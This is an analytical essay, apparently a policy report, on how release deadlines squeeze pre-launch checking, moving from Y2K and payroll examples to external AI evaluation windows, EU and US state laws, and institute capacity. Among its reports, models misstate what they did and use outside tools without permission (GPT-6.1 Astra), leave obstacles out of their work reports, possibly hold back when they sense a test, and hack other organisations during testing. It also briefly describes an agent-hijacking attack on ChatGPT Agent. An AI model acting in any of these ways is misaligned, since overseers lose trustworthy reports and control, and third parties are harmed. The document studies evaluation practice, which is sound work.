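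Deadlines also force people to make choices they would rather avoid. Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete list of its computer systems until the year 2000 forced them to make one, and agencies then had to decide which systems mattered most. A shared date is especially useful when organisations depend on one another, since a repaired system may still fail if it receives bad data from an unrepaired one. A date that everyone believes in can also attract money and senior managers' attention that a vague warning can't.

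An agency that skipped its tests in 1999 risked a public failure within hours of 1 January 2000, so it had a reason to do the work well as well as on time. The payroll department, however, can meet its 1 April deadline just by switching the system on. The minister could fix this by promising instead that all 40,000 staff will get the right pay on 1 April, whichever system produces it. The department would then have a reason to finish the tests and keep the old system ready.

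### When repair can replace checking

Fixing faults after a launch is a reasonable substitute for finding them beforehand if the harm is small, people notice it quickly, and someone can undo it. The cases below range from faults that met all three conditions to one that did serious and often permanent harm:

| Fault | Harm | When people noticed | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A New York video shop charged for a 100-year rental | One bill for $91,250 | Almost certainly at once | Yes |
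| Medicare providers sent in claims dated 1900 or 2099 | At least 50,475 returned claims | When the claims came back | Yes, by sending them again |
| Phoenix paid people the wrong amounts | Pay errors for 30% of employees early on, and 51% a year later | Within weeks | Yes, but far too slowly |
| A hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome | About 150 wrong screening results | After four months | Often not |

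The first two faults needed little checking in advance. Phoenix is harder to classify. A clerk can easily correct one wrong payslip, but errors arrived faster than the clerks could correct them, and some employees couldn't afford to wait. When a fault might affect thousands of people at once, the department should work out how many corrections its staff can make in a week before relying on them.

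The screening error happened because a computer system miscalculated women's ages from January 2000. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that a hospital in Sheffield told women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome that their risk was low. Four of them gave birth to babies with the condition, and two others decided late to have abortions. Correcting the software could not restore the time the women had lost for making their choices.

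Better monitoring would have helped. If the errors were spread evenly over the four months, staff who noticed an unusual fall in high-risk results after one month could have limited them to about 40. But not all monitoring would catch such errors. Current English guidance, *Down’s syndrome, Edwards’ syndrome and Patau’s syndrome screening*, has clinics check that they have each woman's result within three working days, which would catch a lost sample but not a wrong result that arrived on time. Even perfect monitoring would have come too late for some of the first 40 women, so the age calculation needed a proper test before January.

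The payroll testers can use the same three conditions to decide what to test in their five weeks. A misprinted logo can wait until after the launch. Part-time pay and pension contributions should come first. A wrong payment can leave someone unable to pay the rent, and an employee may not notice a pension mistake for twenty years.

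## AI release dates and the time left for outside testing

External evaluators have often had about one week to test a new AI model before it goes on sale, while the payroll testers have five weeks to check the functions that matter most. An AI developer can usually postpone a launch without leaving anyone unpaid, so its dates should be easier to move than the payroll department's.

### What commits a developer to a date

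A developer has an external commitment only if it has promised a date to someone outside the company. Public commitments are the easiest to document, because anyone can compare the promise with what happened. In 2025, for example, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had missed its deadline for a promised safety report.

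A launch event can also create a deadline, since customers and journalists expect to see something new. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its 2026 developer conference. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI had presented new products at the event in the past. The timing was awkward, but Mediafax doesn't report that OpenAI had promised the model for the conference.

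A developer's contract with a partner could set a deadline and a penalty for missing it, as British government contracts do. Developers rarely publish such contracts, so it's hard to know how common these terms are.

Investors may expect a launch without having a date in writing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before its rival Anthropic went public. OpenAI was raising money at the time at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It may well have wanted to launch before Anthropic's listing, but the timing alone can't show that it had promised anyone a date.

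Rivals' releases put pressure on a company even when it has not committed to a release date. The company may lose customers if it falls behind, but it has no deadline to miss and can decide each week whether to wait longer.

Before calling a release date a commitment, we would want to know who made the promise and to whom, what date it named, and what the developer would lose by missing it. The October date for GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't meet this test. Zeff (2026) described it as the company's plan in the article that reported the release's cancellation, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

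A developer can ease schedule pressure from its own commitments by writing a contract clause that lets it postpone a launch for safety reasons, or by announcing a model without a date. It can't do much on its own about pressure from a rival's launch.

### From a nearly final model to a launch

During training, a developer saves versions of its model, called checkpoints. Once one of them is close to final, the remaining steps are roughly these:

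1. The developer gives the evaluators access to the checkpoint, usually over the internet.
2. The evaluators connect their tests, run them and study the results.
3. They report their findings to the developer.
4. The developer fixes what it can and tests the changes.
5. Its managers make the go/no-go decision.
6. It publishes a system card, the document that reports the model's tests and safeguards.

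Suppose a developer allows four weeks from checkpoint to launch, with two days for arranging access, 16 for testing, two for reporting, six for fixes and two for the decision. If the checkpoint arrives a week late and access takes three extra days, the evaluators have six days left for testing. The developer could shorten the time for fixes instead, but then it might launch with a problem the evaluators had found.

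OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI therefore had six days to act on the results before release. That could be enough time to change which requests the model refuses, but probably not to retrain it.

The model may also change while evaluators are testing it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using or overseeing them, received one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. A new checkpoint may behave differently, so evaluators have to decide which tests to repeat.

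Fixes can also reduce the time left for testing. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter version, Sol, were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models would refuse. A change like this needs its own test when the least time remains before release.

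The outside evaluators can only advise on the final decision. Under the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's own Safety Advisory Group may review its judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. No outside evaluator has a hold point, so the launch can go ahead even if time runs out before they finish their tests.

### How long outside testers have had

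In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compiled a table of the testing times that developers and evaluators had made public. An AI model did much of the research. miclchen made spot checks and corrections but advises readers to confirm the figures in the original documents. We therefore treat the table as a good guide to how long these tests usually take, but wouldn't rely on any single row. OpenAI made the GPT and o-series models, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

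| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, or 15 days according to the system card |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
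| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days equal three weeks.

The median testing time in the table is eight days. Every test was shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The times did not shrink steadily, though, since METR had a week for GPT-4.5 and then three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5.

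The table stops in April 2026 because we have no confirmed length for the tests of OpenAI's newest models, though we can name the evaluators. UK AISI and Apollo evaluated GPT-6 Astra, according to the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi lists UK AISI, SecureBio, Sequitur Research and the security company Irregular as evaluators of GPT-6.2.

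These figures are imperfect, partly because testers may have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent at least two or three days of its one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 trying to break the model's safeguards. Many developers also don't disclose how long outside tests took. If they are more willing to disclose long tests than short ones, the typical test is even shorter than the table suggests.

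The tested model may also differ from the one that people can use. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the company added stricter safeguards at launch, according to RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra зламала найскладніший кібертест британського уряду*. Switching the safeguards off is a sensible way to find out what a model can do if somebody gets past them, but it can't show how well they work.

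City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this reckless. The table partly supports this complaint. METR had seven days for GPT-4.5, but OpenAI gave it three weeks with GPT-5 a few months later.

We know of no study that links the length of these tests to harm after release. Such a study would be difficult because there are few models and many testing times are secret. Developers might also give the riskiest models the longest tests, which could make long tests look harmful. Even for drugs, where researchers have dates and safety records for hundreds of approvals, it remains unclear whether those approved near a deadline are less safe.

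### What a short test can miss

We have better evidence of how time limits affect what evaluators can report. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It needed to develop new experiments and expected them to take significant time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint.

Apollo was right not to pass or fail the model without enough evidence, and readers of the system card could at least see that an assessment was missing. But Anthropic launched the model anyway, so the missing assessment delayed the release no more than a favorable one would have.

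Evaluators may also be unable to use all the time they have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that researchers often share a single connection to a model, with limits on its use.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 2,000 runs. Four evaluators share a connection that allows 2,000 runs a day, so each gets 500. This is the chance that one evaluator sees the behaviour at least once:

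| Testing time | Runs | Chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,500 | 53% |
| 7 days | 3,500 | 83% |
| 12 days | 6,000 | 95% |

If the developer quadrupled the limit, three days would give the same 95% chance as 12. A developer that can't move its launch could therefore still make outside testing much better by giving evaluators more access.

More test runs won't help if the evaluator has misunderstood a problem. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two flaws but at first thought OpenAI's protections kept attackers from using them. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that this attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would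 have reported both flaws as harmless.

Evaluators also need time to make sense of conflicting results. According to thezvi's summary of the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model. SecureBio found both improvements and declines, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that the model sensed it was being tested and held back, deliberately or not. But the evaluators may have measured different skills, and finding out would take more experiments.

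Longer tests would not necessarily help when a model can tell it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test in week one may also recognise it in week four. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Many of these limits arise because developers give access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why tests are short and access is limited. An evaluator who asks for another week, or publishes harsh criticism, may worry about being left out next time. Axios gives no example of an evaluator changing a finding for this reason, and Apollo was evidently willing to withhold its assessment of Opus 4.6. But evaluators still have an incentive to soften bad news, and outsiders can't easily tell whether one has done so.

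### Safety documents that arrived late

A developer facing a deadline can also launch on time and publish the documentation later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which serves the same purpose as a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that the card still hadn't appeared on 9 April.

In 2023, Google promised at the White House to publish a safety report for every major new public model that was more powerful than existing ones. It made similar promises to the G7 countries and at a summit in Seoul. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and would publish the report later. Without the report, nobody outside Google could check how thorough the tests were.

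Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published a system card late, releasing the one for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool itself. Promises to publish these documents were voluntary, and companies could launch without keeping them, so the documents were the easiest thing to postpone.

OpenAI has done better with its recent flagship models. It published a system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, 3 September 2026, and did the same with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Customers could read each card before deciding whether to use the model, but the cards came too late for outside experts to question the evidence before launch.

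A system card that arrives on time may still need corrections. Nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. It had already rewritten parts of the section on alignment (how well a model does what people intend). It added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". We can't tell whether OpenAI would have caught these problems with another week before launch. Some of the other updates only covered new products, so the number of revisions isn't a good measure of haste.

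### When the date gave way

Developers have postponed or cancelled several releases in 2026. On 26 June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he didn't like the government choosing the customers.

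Three months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for its own reasons. Zeff reported on 28 September that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

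OpenAI's recent releases probably made this decision easier. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had also released two smaller models the week before. A payroll department in the same position would have a working system with a new contract for it.

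The older model also gave OpenAI a baseline. A tester who could show that the new model misreported its actions more often than the current product would have a specific reason to stop the release, whereas a warning that it "may be dangerous" can start a long argument in a go/no-go meeting. Another incident would also have been particularly embarrassing after a summer in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems.

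Outside testing doesn't seem to have played much part. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal tests. The case is good evidence that a developer can stop a launch when it controls the date, but little evidence of what a longer outside test would have achieved.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation. Since it had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. By then, OpenAI had also paused and then resumed training its most capable models, and had cut off the models' internet access.

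It's less clear whether OpenAI had solved the problems that made it cancel GPT-6.1. Both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but their reports on their work were more likely to leave out obstacles they had met. The system card covers this in a separate section called "Blocker Deception". One of the two complaints about GPT-6.1 was also that it didn't report its work truthfully.

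OpenAI said it was still investigating the cause of the fault when it launched the new models. This is somewhat like the Energy Department letting a reactor start with "post-start" findings, and it may be reasonable if users know about the fault and the harm is small. The new models are compared with GPT-6 Astra, so this doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the cancelled model. To show that it kept to the same standard, OpenAI would need to publish results for all three models on the same tests.

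On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, giving it six more weeks to put extra staff on safety work and set up more secure computers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

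Amodei said no particular safety problem had prompted the decision, and that launch delays had been costly. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, and its new shareholders didn't prevent it from waiting. But as far as we know, it didn't have to break a published release date. A promise to wait will mean more if Anthropic keeps it while a rival is launching a better model.

### Harm before the public release

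Some evaluators think testing just before a launch is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reports. He thinks a capable model whose aims differ from its developer's could do damage during training or internal tests.

The events of 2026 support him. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations. In July, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. An outside test just before launch would have come too late to prevent this harm.

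Moving outside tests earlier also carries a risk. Meta said that its model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing by Irregular because a "misconfiguration" had left the model with internet access. Outside evaluators can cause the accidents they are trying to prevent, especially if they have to set up a dangerous test in a hurry. The time allowed for arranging access should therefore include time to check that the model can't get out of the test environment.

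Keeping a model inside the company reduces some risks, but an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that it "doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added checks before internal use. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also introduced alignment tests that can block internal use of Astra models.

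Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help research future ones. The wait is longer than most of the outside tests in the table, but it will do little good unless somebody tests the model during that time.

Earlier testing could also relieve the pressure of a launch date. Evaluators who follow a model through training can find out months before release which experiments they need. Apollo's current four-month pilot assessment inside OpenAI, which covers training and internal use, may give it more of the time it lacked with Opus 4.6. However, thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

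We don't think these checks can replace a test before launch. Suppose a fault causes serious harm in one conversation in a million. If 500 employees each have 40 conversations a day, they will encounter it about once every 50 days. If the public has 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Members of the public may also try to misuse the model, which most employees have no reason to do.

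The model also changes during training, so a test in the third month can't show whether the final safeguards work, just as an early payroll test can't show whether the complete system will pay people correctly. Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for models that can act on their own, because even one run with internet access can do damage. The risk of misuse and rare mistakes still grows most at the public launch.

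Relying on checks during development has another disadvantage. Outsiders don't normally know when a developer's employees start using a new model, so a company could rush that decision without anyone noticing. The date of a launch is public, so outsiders can work out how long the evaluators had.

### When tests run by themselves

Another objection is that counting days makes little sense when computers do the testing. When the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its tests, the company pointed to its automated tools. A computer can run thousands of tests overnight that would take people months. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks to look for misbehaviour.

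Automated tests can also run throughout development. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that companies are building systems to do this instead of relying on one final assessment, and that OpenAI combines automated tests with deeper expert reviews.

For its hardest hacking test, UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without planting any way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

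Running all 12 attempts one after another would take about a week, and running them together would take perhaps a day. Either way, they would cost about $2,000. Three working days are enough to run them together, but the institute took five months to build the network. An evaluator can learn a lot in three days if it has a suitable test ready, but very little if it has to design a new one. A faster computer would not have solved this problem, which Apollo had with Claude Opus 4.6.

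Good tests also become too easy as models improve. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra did so too. The institute called the results a minimum because the models may be capable of more than the test required. It will probably have to build a harder test to find the next model's limits.

Other difficult tests can be expensive to build. One company told Axios that it had been asked to make a harder security test using unpublished flaws, and that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

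A fast test can also measure the wrong thing. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. An automated test could run a million single questions in a day and still miss a model that gives dangerous advice after ten friendly messages. Someone has to think of that possibility, write the longer test and read enough of the answers to check the automatic scoring.

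Calendar time is a poor measure of how much automated testing was done, but a better measure of how much time people had to think. Software researchers dealt with a similar problem by measuring testing effort instead of weeks, and AI developers could do the same in their system cards. Besides the dates, a card could list the number of runs, the limits on access, the checkpoint and safeguards tested, and any planned tests that were not finished. Readers could then distinguish a well-prepared three-day test from one in which the evaluators spent the first two days waiting for access.

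## Government and legal checks on AI systems before release

An AI developer can publish a full account of a three-day test and still launch on schedule. Outside evaluators can't prevent this because they can only advise. A law could strengthen the evaluators' position by requiring developers to test a model before release, publish the results, or hire an auditor to review their work afterwards. It could also let a public body stop a release, as a nuclear regulator can at a hold point.

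The table shows what the main laws provide in December 2026:

| Law | Test before release? | Publish? | Outside audit? | Can a public body stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Yes | A summary of training data; the risk report goes to the regulator | The European Commission can evaluate a model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
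| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | An entry in a register, for many systems | Outside bodies certify some systems | National authorities can withdraw a system |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes, by launch day | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes | Every year from 2028 | Not through the audit |

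### The American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could still comply by reporting that.

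The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If a week's delay cost it a week's sales, it would lose nearly ten times the maximum penalty for one violation.

New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act drops this ban and is much closer to California's law. The ban would have let developers judge the risk first, but it would have given the state grounds to sue over a release.

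Illinois also requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law, including the duty to publish a framework that describes how it uses outside evaluators. A developer that commits to very little testing in its framework could pass the audit after doing very little.

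An annual audit won't coincide with most launches, so a model released in January might be eleven months old when the auditor examines it. But the auditor could still discover that managers had ignored their own stop conditions, and managers who expect an auditor to read their meeting minutes may behave better before a launch.

### What Europe requires before a launch

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. These developers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

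The Commission can also test a model itself. The act mentions access through a developer's online interface and other technical means, including source code. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would add the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the computers that run it, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It argued that listing these explicitly would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over access.

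However, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Most follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply with the act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part about systemic risk. Under the code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

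The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the developer's report by launch day. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, but the developer must send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The public could then have the model for three weeks before the office has the complete test results.

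An early draft of the code gave the regulator a bigger role. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that the draft called for independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". Under the final code, the developer appoints outside evaluators and the AI Office receives the results.

### The twenty-day standard

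The code requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The code's example is "a period of at least 20 business days", described as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

Twenty business days are 28 calendar days. In our earlier example of a four-week schedule from checkpoint to launch, the testers had 16 days. Giving them 28 would lengthen the whole schedule to 40 days, or nearly six weeks.

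The 20 days cover preparation as well as tests on the finished model, so an evaluator who spends 15 days preparing on an older model and five testing the new one has arguably had the full period. Counting preparation can be reasonable if the test takes much longer to build than to run. It also means a three-day testing window doesn't prove that a developer has departed from the code.

A developer must normally give outside evaluators adequate time too, but it doesn't need to use any in two cases:

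- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that the developer has already assessed or that was on the market before the code came out. The new model must not raise materially different dangers, and its scores on relevant capability tests must be no higher, apart from minor increases that add no material risk.
- The developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

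A cheaper version of an existing model could well qualify for the first exception, but a new flagship would be less likely to, because developers usually release flagships for their higher scores. The second exception is more worrying when many launches coincide, because good evaluators may already be busy.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a similar standard called AEF-1. miclchen quotes its advice that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to evaluate "substantially novel systems". "Necessary" is stronger than the code's "appropriate", but AEF-1 applies the figure to novel systems, while the code applies it to most risks and methods. AEF-1 also covers the evaluator's freedom in more detail. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under AEF-1, evaluators should have enough access and computing power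 to explore unexpected results, and should control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the findings.

Neither standard makes 20 days a legal minimum. AEF-1 binds evaluators and developers only if they put it in a contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, but it can show its compliance in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless describes the code as "a minimum standard of practice" that may influence what people expect of developers elsewhere.

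It's hard to tell whether developers follow the 20-day advice. They must tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave evaluators, but the public may never see the number of days. The reported tests were all shorter than 20 days. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the launch, so its testing meets the figure only if all the time between access and release is counted. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published a finding on any developer's testing time.

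### How many models the institutes can test

Longer tests require more staff. When the code was published, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, within a team of 200 implementing the whole act. The Commission says the entire AI Office has more than 125 staff, many of whom do other work, such as promoting European AI. The experts also complained that staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of watching what was coming next.

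Britain's AISI has no law to enforce, but it has had more success in hiring. The chairs credit its higher pay, quick recruitment and trips to California to find candidates. Its forerunner started in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 AI systems in two years.

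America's CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, started with much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024. It doesn't appear to publish regular staff counts. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, like the British institute's arrangements with developers.

Not every institute can run a test. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network with ten member institutes. The members that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute helped with annotation at first and later designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU AI Office has more legal power over developers than any of the other institutes, but the study uses it as the example of a body that runs tests others have designed.

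The network can still save its members work. AISI says the network has completed its first best-practice guidance, partly to make evaluations easier to compare. If two institutes test in the same way, one may be able to use the other's results instead of repeating the test.

To see what capacity means for a launch date, suppose an institute has four teams and a full review takes one team five weeks, with four for testing and one for setup and reporting. If the teams work 46 weeks a year, each can complete nine reviews, so the institute can complete 36 a year.

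That might be enough for a while. The code's chairs assumed that five to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. Fifteen companies would need 30 reviews a year if each released two models annually, but 45 if each released three.

Timing causes trouble much sooner, because four teams can start only four reviews in the same week. Suppose eight developers send their models in one week and all plan to launch six weeks later. Eight full reviews need 40 weeks of team time, and the institute has 24. It could review four models fully and spend one week on each of the others, or spend three weeks on each model. Reviewing all eight fully would require eight teams, which could complete 72 reviews over the year.

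Releases do come close together. For example, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR tested for one week each, were both released in February 2025. As with the queue of payroll certificates, a small institute would gain more from spreading out launches than from a higher yearly total. But developers are unlikely to share their launch plans with one another, and competition law may discourage it. A public institute could collect the dates confidentially and tell each developer when the institute's teams are free.

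More staff would not give an institute the right to see a model. Adan and colleagues define independence partly by whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish freely, continue across several releases and test aggressively without risking their access. The British and American institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers for wages, but a developer can still refuse to provide its next model. The EU has less testing experience but can demand access by law.

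### Europe moves its own deadline

The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Before selling such a system, a supplier must check that it meets the law's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Suppliers can do many of these checks themselves, but some systems need a certificate from an outside body.

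Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The law postponed the first date by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the second by a year to 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun and stayed in place.

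Late technical standards were the Commission's main reason. The act calls for systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or which attacks to test. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to supply these details by April 2025 but missed the deadline. Several countries were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

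A company can comply without an official standard, but it has to work out its own tests and hope that the regulator accepts them. A large company can more easily pay lawyers and engineers to do this than a firm with 20 employees can. Outside certifiers also need a common standard, because without one they may reach opposite conclusions about similar systems. We think the missing standards justified some delay.

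Late standards probably weren't the only reason the EU postponed the duties. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, arguing that complicated rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete. The Commission first proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed the standards were ready, with a final date as a backstop. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. The duties will now start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU postpones them a second time.

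Supporters see the postponement as prudent because, if the rules had begun in August 2026, suppliers might have produced rushed paperwork that showed little about safety, or withdrawn useful products. Regulators would also have had to work without agreed tests. Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed the Omnibus as a rollback of promised protections.

The postponement also rewarded delay, since a company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing over a rival that waited. Some of the experts who help write the standards work for companies that may benefit if the standards are late. This isn't evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and measurable rules for such varied systems are hard to write. But the next deadline will be less convincing because the first one moved.

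The delay will also have lasting effects, because systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until the supplier significantly changes their design. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the checks it would have needed under the original timetable.

Unlike the extension for medical devices, the AI postponement doesn't require companies to apply for anything by the original deadline. The EU could have asked suppliers to register their high-risk systems by August 2026 and submit a test plan in exchange for the extension. Regulators would then know how many systems to expect in December 2027.

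### The Pentagon's thirty days

A government can also influence checking through what it buys. The US defence department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wants "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set this goal in an AI strategy he sent to senior officials on 9 January 2026. The strategy makes this speed of deployment "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

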